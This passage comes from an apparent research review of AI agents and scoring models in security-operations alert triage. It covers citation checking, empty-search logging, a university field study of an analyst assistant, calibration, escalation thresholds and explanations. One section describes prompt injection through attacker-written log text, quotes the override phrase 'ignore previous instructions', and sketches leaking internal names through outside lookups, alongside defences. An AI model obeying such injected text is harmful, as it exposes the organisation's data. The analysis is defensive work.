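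Simple software could catch this kind of mistake by searching the alert and the stored responses for every address, domain and file fingerprint in the draft. It would not have caught the Companion's error on the IP-lookup ticket, because that malware sample did appear in the alert, as a link to background reading. So a citation has to show the analyst what kind of source it points to as well as where to find it, since a log of activity on a computer supports a claim about that computer but the documentation for a detection rule doesn't.

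Agents need to record searches that find nothing as carefully as those that find something. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a ReAct agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. For harmless alerts, whether the searches found anything made almost no difference to the decisions of any of the five agents. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong log or the wrong hour. Part of the gap between the two dismissal rates could arise because attacks that leave few traces are harder to recognise anyway. But two of the agents made similar decisions once they had found records, and the one that more often found none missed more attacks, which suggests that poor searching caused many of the misses.

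The researchers' own design writes every result to a ledger that agents can add to but not overwrite. Each entry's label shows whether the call found matching records, ran and found nothing, or failed. The design treats an empty search as a gap in the investigation, and it closes an alert only with positive evidence of a harmless explanation or after a reasonably complete search. On average it made 4.8 tool calls before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

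The ledger and the search rules may account for more of the improvement than the agents that challenge and judge the verdict. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent working alone had an F1 score of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full design, a difference that could be due to chance. The best of the ordinary agents scored 0.744 on the full set. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had adjusted their agents' instructions on other alerts from the same simulated network. They have not yet tested whether the ledger helps human analysts.

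Some investigations have to go much further back than five lookups. To learn how an intruder got in, an analyst traces which program started which, and where its files came from, back to the point of entry. A busy program can touch thousands of files, so the possible paths multiply quickly, and missing records break the trail. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, worked on this problem with the SOC of an internet company that has billions of users. The company's existing language-model workflow processed tens of thousands of alerts a day but still left thousands for people. Their system repeatedly queries backwards and uses a language model to filter the results. An investigation takes less than four minutes and costs under $0.10, so the main expense of using such an agent is likely to be the analyst's time spent checking its findings.

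### Text that an attacker may have written

Outsiders write much of the text in a SOC's evidence, including email subject lines, attachment names and the URLs recorded in web server logs. An agent reads this text along with its instructions, which makes prompt injection possible.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no internal separation between commands and data. Marking outsiders' text, for example by enclosing it in tags, makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even less effective, because an attacker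 can reword them endlessly.

David C therefore puts more weight on limits that ordinary software enforces, and repeats the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A triage agent can't follow this rule strictly, because its logs are full of text from strangers, and dropping to a stranger's privileges would stop it from searching the SIEM. Read-only tools are a compromise, but they can still leak data. The Companion's tools include general web search and outside reputation services, and every query to them sends some text outside the university's network. An attacker could use an injected instruction to try to get an internal name into such a query. A SOC could reduce this risk by allowing outside lookups only for addresses, domains and file fingerprints that appear in the alert or the logs.

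Marking also helps the analyst. If a draft quotes a log line exactly and labels it as an outsider's text, the analyst can see any instruction hidden in the line, which a paraphrase would conceal, and treat it as evidence of an attack.

David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early ones may show up as failed calls. On the 108 university tickets, researchers recorded two invalid calls, both ordinary mistakes. The Companion gave an internet address to a tool that takes domains, and it called another tool by a name that didn't exist. If failures are that rare in normal use, a SOC has time to investigate each one.

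### What analysts kept from the Companion's drafts

The two doctoral students who built the Companion first used it on their own shifts. For the last four months of the fourteen-month study, they opened it to analysts with at least six months in the job whom the SOC's managers considered experienced. Banstola and colleagues analysed the 108 tickets that six of these analysts ran through it between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Of those tickets, 100 came from three analysts.

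For each ticket, the two researchers compared the Companion's draft with the report that the analyst filed. Both coded the first 30 tickets and settled their differences, then coded the other 78 independently, with almost complete agreement (0.965 on a scale that corrects for chance). They also calculated a draft reuse score, which measures how similar the words of the two texts are, regardless of order. Reports that copied the draft verbatim had a median score of 99.6%. A score near 50% means almost no reuse, because even reports that analysts wrote from scratch mention the same addresses, devices and rules as the draft, and these had a median of 51.3%.

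Median reuse was 96.7% and the mean was 85.5%. The mean is lower because analysts tended either to keep a draft nearly whole or to rewrite it, with 59 tickets scoring at least 95% and 28 scoring below 75%. But the score barely drops when analysts delete text. RapidFuzz, the software library that computes it, gives 100% whenever every word in one text also occurs in the other, no matter how much longer the other is, so an analyst could cut half of a draft and the score would still be 100%. The most common kind of partial reuse was to remove the Companion's recommendation and keep the rest. Analysts did this on 20 tickets, and the median score for those tickets was 97.9%.

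Analysts kept at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. Part of this gap comes from the counting method, since one surviving passage counts as keeping the text, but a verdict can't be partly kept. Analysts kept the whole text verbatim on only 32% of tickets. The gap still shows that a high reuse score doesn't mean analysts agreed with the draft.

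The published counts are enough to reconstruct what happened to each verdict:

| Companion's draft | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 of the Companion's verdicts, making 34 of them milder. They accepted all 38 drafts that called an alert benign. In Microsoft's phishing trial, verdicts of this kind led people to overlook malicious emails. Because nobody independently re-investigated the tickets and attacks are so rare, the analysts' agreement on those 38 alerts is little evidence that the Companion is accurate. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it and may have avoided the ones they expected it to get wrong.

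On four of the seven tickets that the Companion drafted as malicious and the analyst reported as benign, the university's firewall had already dropped the incoming traffic. The Companion called the traffic malicious because it matched a signature for an attacker's control server, and the analyst called it benign because the firewall had blocked it. Both could be right. A report form with separate fields for whether the activity was hostile and whether it succeeded would have removed most of that disagreement and kept a record of the attempt.

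Recommendations followed a similar pattern. Analysts deleted the proposed action on 34 tickets and never added a stronger one. Two of those deletions were unrelated to the quality of the Companion's recommendations, because someone had already disabled the account or blocked the traffic.

### Why screenshots may have changed adoption

At first the Companion reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Analysts told the researchers that they always attached screenshots of VirusTotal, the SIEM and other sources to their own reports. On 28 May the builders therefore added a browser that opens the page behind each lookup and captures a screenshot of it for the draft. The model handles only text, so it can't produce these screenshots itself, though it can still invent a sentence about a VirusTotal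 result.

The researchers noticed an obvious change in attitude. The Companion handled about 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four weeks of the record. Analysts kept at least some of its screenshots on 95 of the 105 later tickets, and all of the screenshots on 78.

Median reuse also rose, from 50.0% to 96.7%, but only three tickets came before the change. Two of those three scored below 75%, as did about a quarter of the later tickets. Three tickets picked at random from the later group would therefore include at least two such scores about 15% of the time, so Banstola and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. The rise in use is better evidence, but it took more than two months, and other things changed in that time. The analysts got used to the tool, the builders swapped the model and revised its standard instructions, and different people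 were on shift from week to week.

Even if the screenshots caused the rise, there are two possible reasons. Banstola and colleagues think analysts accepted the drafts because they could now verify them at a glance. But the SOC's reports had to contain screenshots anyway, so the new drafts also saved analysts the work of adding them, whether or not they looked at the pictures. On 51 tickets, analysts attached at least one image of their own, which suggests that they still opened some sources themselves. A trial could separate the two reasons by giving some analysts ready-made screenshots and others a link from each claim to the stored response. The links would make the claims just as easy to check, but analysts would still have to attach the screenshots themselves.

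A screenshot proves that a source returned a certain result. Sometimes it also exposes a bad search. One analyst saw from a screenshot that a query had found nothing because it covered only one type of log. But a screenshot can't prove that the result is relevant to the alert. On the IP-lookup ticket, the Companion looked up the infostealer sample on VirusTotal. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine evidence about the malware, but nobody had found that malware on the computer. The experiments on explanations test how much over-reliance falls when checking is easier.

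### Local knowledge that the Companion lacked

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs the tunnelling service behind 15 of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign. The free service makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from outside through a web address made of four random words. Attackers also use it to control infected machines. Banstola and colleagues reproduce a sample alert in which the supplier says it can't tell what caused the traffic and asks the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate.

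The Companion couldn't tell either, because its tools didn't include what the analysts knew about students' use of tunnels. The system in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues similarly lacked local information about the nightly backups. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* suggests connecting agents to records of account roles, the purpose of each machine, approved maintenance and recent changes.

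Analysts know that most tunnels are harmless, but an analyst who relied on that alone would close every tunnel alert, including an intruder's. Facts about the particular device are more useful, because a tunnel from a student's laptop is ordinary, while one from a server in the payroll office would need an explanation. The Companion already looks up each device's owner, so it could apply a rule like this if someone wrote it down.

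On all 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. For the 15 tunnel alerts this is understandable, because the analyst knew something that the Companion didn't. The study gives no such explanation for the other 11. The analysts may have had equally good reasons, or they may have removed a real doubt because a report that closes a ticket is supposed to sound settled. Either way, if the same device turns up in an incident a month later, whoever reads the old ticket will find a benign verdict and won't be able to tell whether the analyst had asked the student about the tunnel or had assumed that it was harmless. The ticketing form could instead have a one-line field for the fact that resolved the doubt, which the next investigator or the next version of the Companion could use.

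Analysts also had to fill in the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand on 12 tickets, because the Companion's searches had returned nothing.

### Letting analysts rewrite the instructions

Two analysts can reach the same conclusion in different ways. Some at the university checked every outside address before opening the internal logs. Others identified the device first and stopped as soon as they found an ordinary explanation for the traffic. They also disagreed about how much raw data a report should include. The builders therefore let analysts edit the Companion's system prompt, the standing instructions that set the order in which it works, its reasons for dropping a line of inquiry and how it lays out its report. With some help from the researchers, analysts kept several named versions and switched between them.

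| Instructions in use | Tickets | Median reuse | Mean reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default, new layout only | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

The revised default, in the middle row, changed only the layout of the report, after analysts had told the builders what they wanted to read. Its median came close to that of the personal versions, so most of the increase may reflect drafts that needed less reformatting rather than better investigations. Less reformatting still saves analysts work. But the analysts who wrote their own instructions may also have been the most enthusiastic users, and nobody assigned tickets to the three versions at random.

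Analysts seldom corrected the Companion in conversation. They sent it a further message on 17 of the 108 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format. One message told it that nothing under the university's own domain was malicious. That is useful information about where most of the university's traffic goes, but as a standing instruction it would make the Companion ignore a university server that an intruder had taken over. A SOC that lets analysts edit an agent's instructions should keep a history of the edits and have a second person review any line that marks something as safe.

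Banstola and colleagues estimate, largely from interviews, that the Companion saved its three main users 30–50% of the time they spent on a ticket. One analyst reported saving about half the time, another about 40%, and the third 10 minutes a ticket.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's own estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
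| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

The measured times run from opening the ticket in the Companion to closing it, including any interruptions, so they overstate the work involved. A2 and A3 probably saved time. A5 saved time if most of those 19 tickets were complex and lost time if most were routine, but the study doesn't include that breakdown.

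In the earlier workshop paper, the builders timed themselves on eight tickets, working each once by hand and once with the agent and alternating which came first. Their published times show an average saving of 36%, but the saving depended heavily on the order. The agent saved 56% when the manual attempt came first and 4% when it came second, because people are quicker on a ticket they have already solved. First attempts took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, but they were on different tickets, four for each method. Both studies suggest a saving of about a third, and neither tested it with independent analysts under controlled conditions.

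### Asking for evidence and asking for a verdict

Analysts use a plain chatbot quite differently. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined the 3,090 queries sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024 by 45 analysts at eSentire, which monitors other organisations' networks. The model had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, so analysts pasted in whatever they wanted it to read. About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically what one did. Another 22% were requests for help with wording, and 11% were about code. Exchanges were short, and 41% were a single question.

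Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves. They recommend that investigation tools show log excerpts and commands by default and leave out labels such as "malicious". CSIRO, the Australian science agency that worked on the study with eSentire, describes the result the same way.

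The 4% is weaker support for that advice than it looks. A model that can't see the network is bad at judging whether a command is malicious, and analysts would have known this. Company rules also barred them from pasting in confidential data that a verdict might have depended on. Many of the answers to "what does this do" pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps, so analysts often got something close to a verdict without asking for one. When the university's analysts received a verdict with every draft, they kept two thirds of the verdicts.

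The effect of wrong verdicts in the phishing trial is a better reason to leave out the label. Singh and colleagues did not measure accuracy or speed, and they call for a direct comparison between tools that show evidence and tools that recommend an answer. CSIRO plans to study the eSentire analysts using two years of data and to also analyse their experiences.

Summaries bring a further risk, because readers can't check facts that are left out. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, the study found that fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced factual errors. When analysts wrote summaries with the model, the work took less effort and the results were more readable and consistent.

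Sources and screenshots help expose invented facts but do little to reveal omissions, since every claim in an incomplete report can be fully supported. To notice an omission, the analyst has to know what the report should have contained. On four university tickets, analysts told the Companion that it had skipped a step, and all of them were experienced. A new analyst would need the report to list every lookup the SOC expects for that type of alert, including those that failed, found nothing or never ran.

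## Showing how confident the system is

Detectors and agents often attach a number to a verdict, such as "malicious, 0.87". This number is often not the actual probability of an attack, although most readers take it to mean an 87% chance. Even when it is, an analyst needs to know how high the probability must be before an alert deserves escalation, and in security work that threshold is usually much lower than people expect.

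### Why a score is not a probability

A classifier is trained to give attacks higher scores than harmless events. It can do this perfectly even if all its scores are too high or too low. If an update halved every score, a ranked queue would stay in the same order, but an alert that used to show 0.8 would now show 0.4.

Training data may also contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Suppose a detector learns from equal numbers of attacks and harmless web requests, and gives one request a score of 0.9. In that mix, the odds of an attack are nine to one. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen point out in *Escalate or Close* (2026) that the same score means a chance of only about 0.9% where one request in 1,000 is an attack, because the odds are then 9 to 999.

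The probability a language model assigns to its answer can also be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike describe training a model on alerts that a large SOC's analysts had labelled. The model reasons in writing and then outputs "malicious" or "benign". The reasoning already contains the answer, so the probability of that last word is close to 1 whether the verdict is right or wrong. Asking a second model to judge the verdict didn't help without further training, because its confidence clustered around 0.73. Its confidence became useful only after they trained it on past verdicts, both right and wrong.

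### Measuring calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match what happens: of all the alerts that show 30%, about 30% turn out to be malicious, and the same holds for every other value. A reliability table tests this by grouping alerts with similar scores. This one covers 50 invented alerts, 13 of them malicious:

| Score shown | Alerts | Malicious | Share malicious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
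| 0.05 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The scores are much too high at the top and slightly too low at the bottom. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each row:

ECE = (20 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.30) / 50 = 0.16

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each alert's score and its outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for a harmless alert), so lower is better. An attack that scored 0.05 has a squared difference of 0.95², or about 0.90, while a harmless alert with the same score has one of 0.0025. The 50 alerts have a Brier score of 0.197.

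A detector that gave all 50 alerts a score of 0.26, the overall share of attacks, would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.192. It would beat the real detector on both measures, but its scores would not help an analyst decide which alert to open first. If the detector instead showed the observed share of attacks for each row, its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would fall to 0.158. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the Brier score penalises poor calibration, as ECE does, but also rewards scores that separate easy cases from hard ones.

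Language models are weaker at separation, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions. If one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5%. A triage agent with the same weakness would have to escalate many alerts that it had judged correctly.

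These measures are unreliable on only a handful of cases. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.505 and a Brier score of 0.496, based on eight cases, for a system that looks for malware in copies of a computer's memory. The Brier score is much worse than the 0.25 the system would get by answering 50% every time, but with so few cases, the researchers treat the results as a sign of failure and not as a measurement.

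### Two corrections, and why they decay

Both common corrections start from alerts whose true labels the SOC knows and that the detector did not train on. Platt scaling, also called sigmoid scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that turns a score s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Platt scaling fits only two numbers, a and b, so a fairly small set of labelled alerts is enough. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. If 30% of the alerts scoring 0.4 were malicious but only 20% of an equal number scoring 0.5, it would merge the two groups and give both 25%. It can follow a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more data and can fit random variation in the data. On the invented alerts, it would replace 0.90 with 0.60, 0.60 with 0.30 and so on.

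Both methods assume that future alerts will resemble the labelled ones. If the share of attacks fell tenfold, to 2.6%, only about 10% of the alerts in the table's top row would be malicious instead of 60%, even though the detector worked as before. Harmless traffic also differs between networks. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. It scored at least 96% of each type of web attack above 0.5, but also 91.8% of the harmless requests in a different, synthetic dataset.

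New attacks can do more damage, because the correction may make the detector confident that an unfamiliar attack is benign. The researchers removed one type of attack at a time from both training and recalibration, including path traversal, in which a request reaches outside a website's folder to read other files. ModernBERT, a small language model they had trained as a detector, gave 37% to 60% of the path traversal attacks less than a 5% probability of being malicious, depending on the training run. Every run still escalated at least 98% of the familiar attacks. The unfamiliar attacks had received scores in a range where almost all the labelled requests were harmless, so Platt scaling gave them a very low probability. Isotonic regression didn't solve the problem. Jev and another commercial model rarely made this mistake, but their makers don't disclose their training data, which may have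 included these attacks.

CrowdStrike's figures show that a confidence threshold can become unreliable within a week. Khanna and colleagues used two weeks of alerts to find a confidence level at which 98.0% of "benign" verdicts were right. In the following week, only 90.8% were right, so about nine of every 100 alerts the system would have closed were malicious, up from two. A simpler model that gave verdicts without reasoning stayed at 98.3%, but it would have closed only 22% of the harmless alerts, compared with 65% for the first system.

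A SOC therefore needs a steady supply of new labels. Blind review of a random sample can provide them, as long as the sample includes low scores, where a mistake does the most harm.

### How likely is likely enough to escalate?

Once a score is a real probability, the decision depends on costs. Let p be the chance that an alert is an attack, C_FN the cost of closing an attack (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of escalating a harmless alert (a false positive). Closing the alert costs p × C_FN on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalation is cheaper when

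(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false escalation, the threshold for escalating is 1/51, or about 2%. An alert that is 5% likely to be an attack is well above it. Of 100 such alerts, five are attacks, so closing them all does 5 × 50 = 250 units of harm, while escalating them all does 95.

If an alert is 5% likely to be an attack and the threshold for escalation is 2%, a "low confidence" label would mislead the analyst. Most people would take it as a reason to close the alert, and others might think the system was unsure of its own estimate. A line such as "5% likely to be an attack; escalate above 2%" rules out both readings and shows the analyst the threshold, so they can challenge it if they think it is wrong.

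The rule assumes that a SOC can handle every alert above the threshold. If 300 alerts a day pass it and analysts have time for 100, they should start with the most likely attacks (if missing any of them would do equal harm) and accept that some worthwhile alerts will go unread. Kisielewicz and colleagues set most of their thresholds by capacity, meaning the share of harmless traffic that reviewers can examine. This requires only the order of the scores, so it works without calibration. But a manager needs calibrated scores to estimate the likely harm from leaving the other alerts unread.

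When the alert threshold is low, the scores also have to be accurate near that threshold, where accuracy is hardest to check. A SOC would have to investigate about 150 alerts from one range of scores and find no attacks to be reasonably sure that fewer than 2% of alerts in that range were attacks.

Some designs close alerts on much weaker grounds. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network and let a language model close any alert it called benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. If that figure were a true probability, the rule would accept up to a 30% chance of an attack, which makes sense only if a miss is at most slightly more than twice as bad as a false escalation. The model removed 90% of the false alarms but also 31–44% of the attacks passed to it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 and adding a limit on a separate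 risk score recovered only about a third of the lost attacks. The model had dismissed the rest with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more.

### A simulated test of the threshold

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the cost rule to UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark of labelled network traffic, treating each record in the test set as an alert. Their two classifiers were logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the traffic, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They set the cost of a miss at ten times that of a false escalation, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%.

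They compared three displays and assumed a rule that analysts would follow with each. Analysts escalate when the raw score reaches 0.5 if they see only a label, and when it reaches 0.7 if they see the score itself. The "aligned" display gives a calibrated probability, an uncertainty band and a recommendation based on the 9% threshold, and analysts always follow the recommendation.

| Classifier | Display | Missed attacks | False escalations | Cost |
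|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Compared with the label alone, the aligned display cut missed attacks by 90% for logistic regression and 99.7% for the random forest. Costs fell to about a sixth of the label-only level for logistic regression and about a fifteenth for the random forest, but false escalations rose by half or slightly more.

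No analyst took part, so the results compare three thresholds rather than three displays. Lowering a threshold from 0.5 to 0.09 is bound to catch more attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir didn't try the 0.09 threshold on raw scores, so it is unknown how much calibration contributed. They conclude that showing raw scores substantially increases missed attacks, but this follows from their assumption that analysts would wait for a score of 0.7, and it holds only for logistic regression. With the random forest, misses barely changed and the total cost fell slightly. The uncertainty band, meant to escalate doubtful alerts between 0.45 and 0.55, had no effect because every alert in that range is already far above the 0.09 threshold.

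The benchmark also contains at least 32,490 attacks. Attacks are so rare in a working SOC that false escalations would make up a far larger share of the cost there than in the benchmark.

Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners, who would each judge the same alerts with all three displays. They left it for future work because they lacked the resources and ethics approval. The study could show whether people follow the aligned display, but not which of its three additions changed their decisions.

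### Numbers, bands and words

Experiments with real people have mostly used other tasks, and their results are less impressive. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to judge from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker gave an answer and then chose between it and the model's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Those workers switched to the model's answer more often when that number was high, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level of the model's confidence.

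The number helped workers calibrate their trust but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. Cases that were hard for the model were hard for people too, so workers who rejected a doubtful answer had no better answer of their own. Analysts may do better when they know something that the model doesn't, as with the university's tunnel alerts. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) did find that people were more accurate when they saw a model's uncertainty as well as its prediction, but the gain was small and only just statistically significant.

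Bands such as "high" and "medium" are most useful if each one calls for a different action. The SOC analysts who worked with Khanna and colleagues were comfortable with automatic closure when 98% of "benign" verdicts were right. That happens to match the threshold for treating a wrongly closed malicious alert as 50 times as bad as an escalated benign one. But 98% is an average, so the least certain alerts in the band are riskier than that. A fixed label can also become out of date. By the following week, closing 100 alerts from that band would have produced a loss of about 460 units under the same weighting, against about 91 for escalating them, and the label would still have been "high confidence".

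Words are easier to read than numbers but vaguer, and a language model's own choice of words is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on exam questions in five languages and asked them to say how sure they were. About 15% of GPT-4o's most confidently worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The smallest model got 49% of such answers wrong. Bilingual participants were also more likely to ignore an expression of doubt in Japanese than in English, so in an international SOC the same label could have different effects depending on its language.

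In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people judged a model's accuracy better when the wording of each answer matched the model's measured confidence. In a SOC, ordinary software could choose the wording instead of the model, based on a calibrated probability, and show the number beside it.

In the largest comparison of formats, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. High-confidence indicators raised the perceived accuracy of an answer only slightly compared with low-confidence ones, from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. This effect did not differ detectably between percentages, labels and speech bubbles. Participants only rated the answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have acted on them.

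Warren and colleagues' interviews are more useful to a designer, though they covered only eight chatbot users. Some took "85% confidence" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was right. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. An analyst who understood "confidence" that way would skip lookups that might expose a mistake, which is another reason to write "likely to be an attack" in full.

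An agent's report makes several claims, and some are better supported than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed confidence information would help 192 people answer medical questions with a model that was wrong half the time. Highlighting the words the model was least sure of made people agree with it more. Showing a score for each step of its reasoning led them to search the web and open sources less often. No format reliably improved accuracy. If analysts reacted the same way, a score beside each finding might discourage them from opening the log behind it. Experiments on alerts are rare, though *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares a confidence display with other kinds of explanation in alert triage.

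### "Cannot tell" as a verdict

A score of 50% could mean that the evidence points both ways or that there is no evidence. An agent whose searches failed should be able to return "cannot tell" and list what is missing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes such a design, in which the agent that makes the final decision can withhold a verdict and ask for another round of searches, specifying what to look for.

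An agent that answers "cannot tell" too often doesn't save operators any work. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tests a system that decides some cases and sends the rest to people. The system had to be right on 95% of the cases it decided. It could decide almost none of the cases using a language model's raw probability, but 42% using a calibrated score that combined several signals.

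When a system passes a case to a person, it should hide its prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) examines images that a model had passed to people. On the images the model had got wrong, people did about as well as chance when working alone and worse than chance when they saw the model's prediction.

Advice also discourages people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. People with access to the advice almost never said "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. The effect may be stronger in a SOC, where analysts have to close tickets.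 The university's analysts often deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty from their reports.

### Confidence is not severity

A single scale from green to red can't show both an alert's severity, meaning the harm an attack would do, and the likelihood that there was an attack. For example, one of CrowdStrike's alerts reported process injection, a technique for hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program. The alert sounded severe because real process injection is serious, but Khanna and colleagues' model classified it as benign with a confidence of 0.99 because an ordinary Windows service had started PowerPoint in the usual way.

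Severity should be counted in the harm of missing an attack. If missing an attack on a payroll server is 1,000 times as bad as a false escalation, the threshold for escalating is about 0.1%, so an alert with a 1% chance of being an attack should go to an analyst. If missing adware is only five times as bad as a false escalation, the threshold is about 17%, and an analyst can close an alert with a 10% chance of being real.

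Showing the chance of an attack on every alert is also safer than showing confidence in whichever verdict the system reached. Otherwise 0.99 can mean near-certain danger on one alert and near-certain safety on the next. If the 0.99 on the PowerPoint alert is calibrated, the chance of an attack is 1%. That is low enough to close the alert on an ordinary laptop, where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false escalation, but not on the payroll server.

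## Explaining a recommendation

A system that gives a verdict and a probability can also give its reasons. Designers hope these reasons will help analysts accept good advice and catch bad advice. In experiments, explanations have often made people agree with a system more, whether it was right or wrong. They have helped people catch mistakes mainly when checking the explanation was much easier than working out the answer alone.

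### One failed login, explained four ways

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, take a line from a server's log as an example. Someone at the address 192.168.3.45 tried to log in to a machine called host01 as "admin", an account that doesn't exist there, and the login failed. Suppose the log holds 40 such failures in five minutes. A detector scores them at 0.90 and raises an alert for anything above 0.50. With these invented numbers, four common kinds of explanation would look like this:

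| Explanation | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Starting score 0.10; account does not exist, +0.35; 40 failures in five minutes, +0.45 |
| Written rationale | "A machine at 192.168.3.45 tried 40 passwords in five minutes for an account that does not exist. This is typical of automated password guessing." |
| Counterfactual | "If the account existed, the score would be 0.40 and there would be no alert." |
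| Similar past cases | Three alerts with the same pattern in the last 90 days: two from the company's own vulnerability scanner, one from an infected laptop |

Feature weights show how much each property of the event raised the score. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, find the weights by experimenting on the detector. LIME scores many altered copies of the event and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score. Suppose the detector gives 0.10 to an ordinary failed login, 0.30 if the account doesn't exist, 0.40 if there are 40 failures, and 0.90 if both are true. SHAP then gives:

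weight of the missing account = ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35

weight of the 40 failures = ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.45

The weights add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90, but they don't show that the detector reacts mostly to the combination. A reader who subtracts 0.35 from 0.90 would expect the same burst against a real account to score 0.55 and still raise an alert, but the detector gives it 0.40.

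The figure in the counterfactual is correct because software changed that one feature and reran the detector. The counterfactual fits in one sentence, but it covers only one change, and somebody has to choose a change worth knowing about.

Weights and counterfactuals both come from tests of the real detector, so they reflect how it behaves, within limits. LIME's weighted sum is an approximation that holds only for events much like the one being explained. SHAP usually estimates its weights, because 30 features have about a billion combinations. Both methods can also test combinations that never occur in real traffic.

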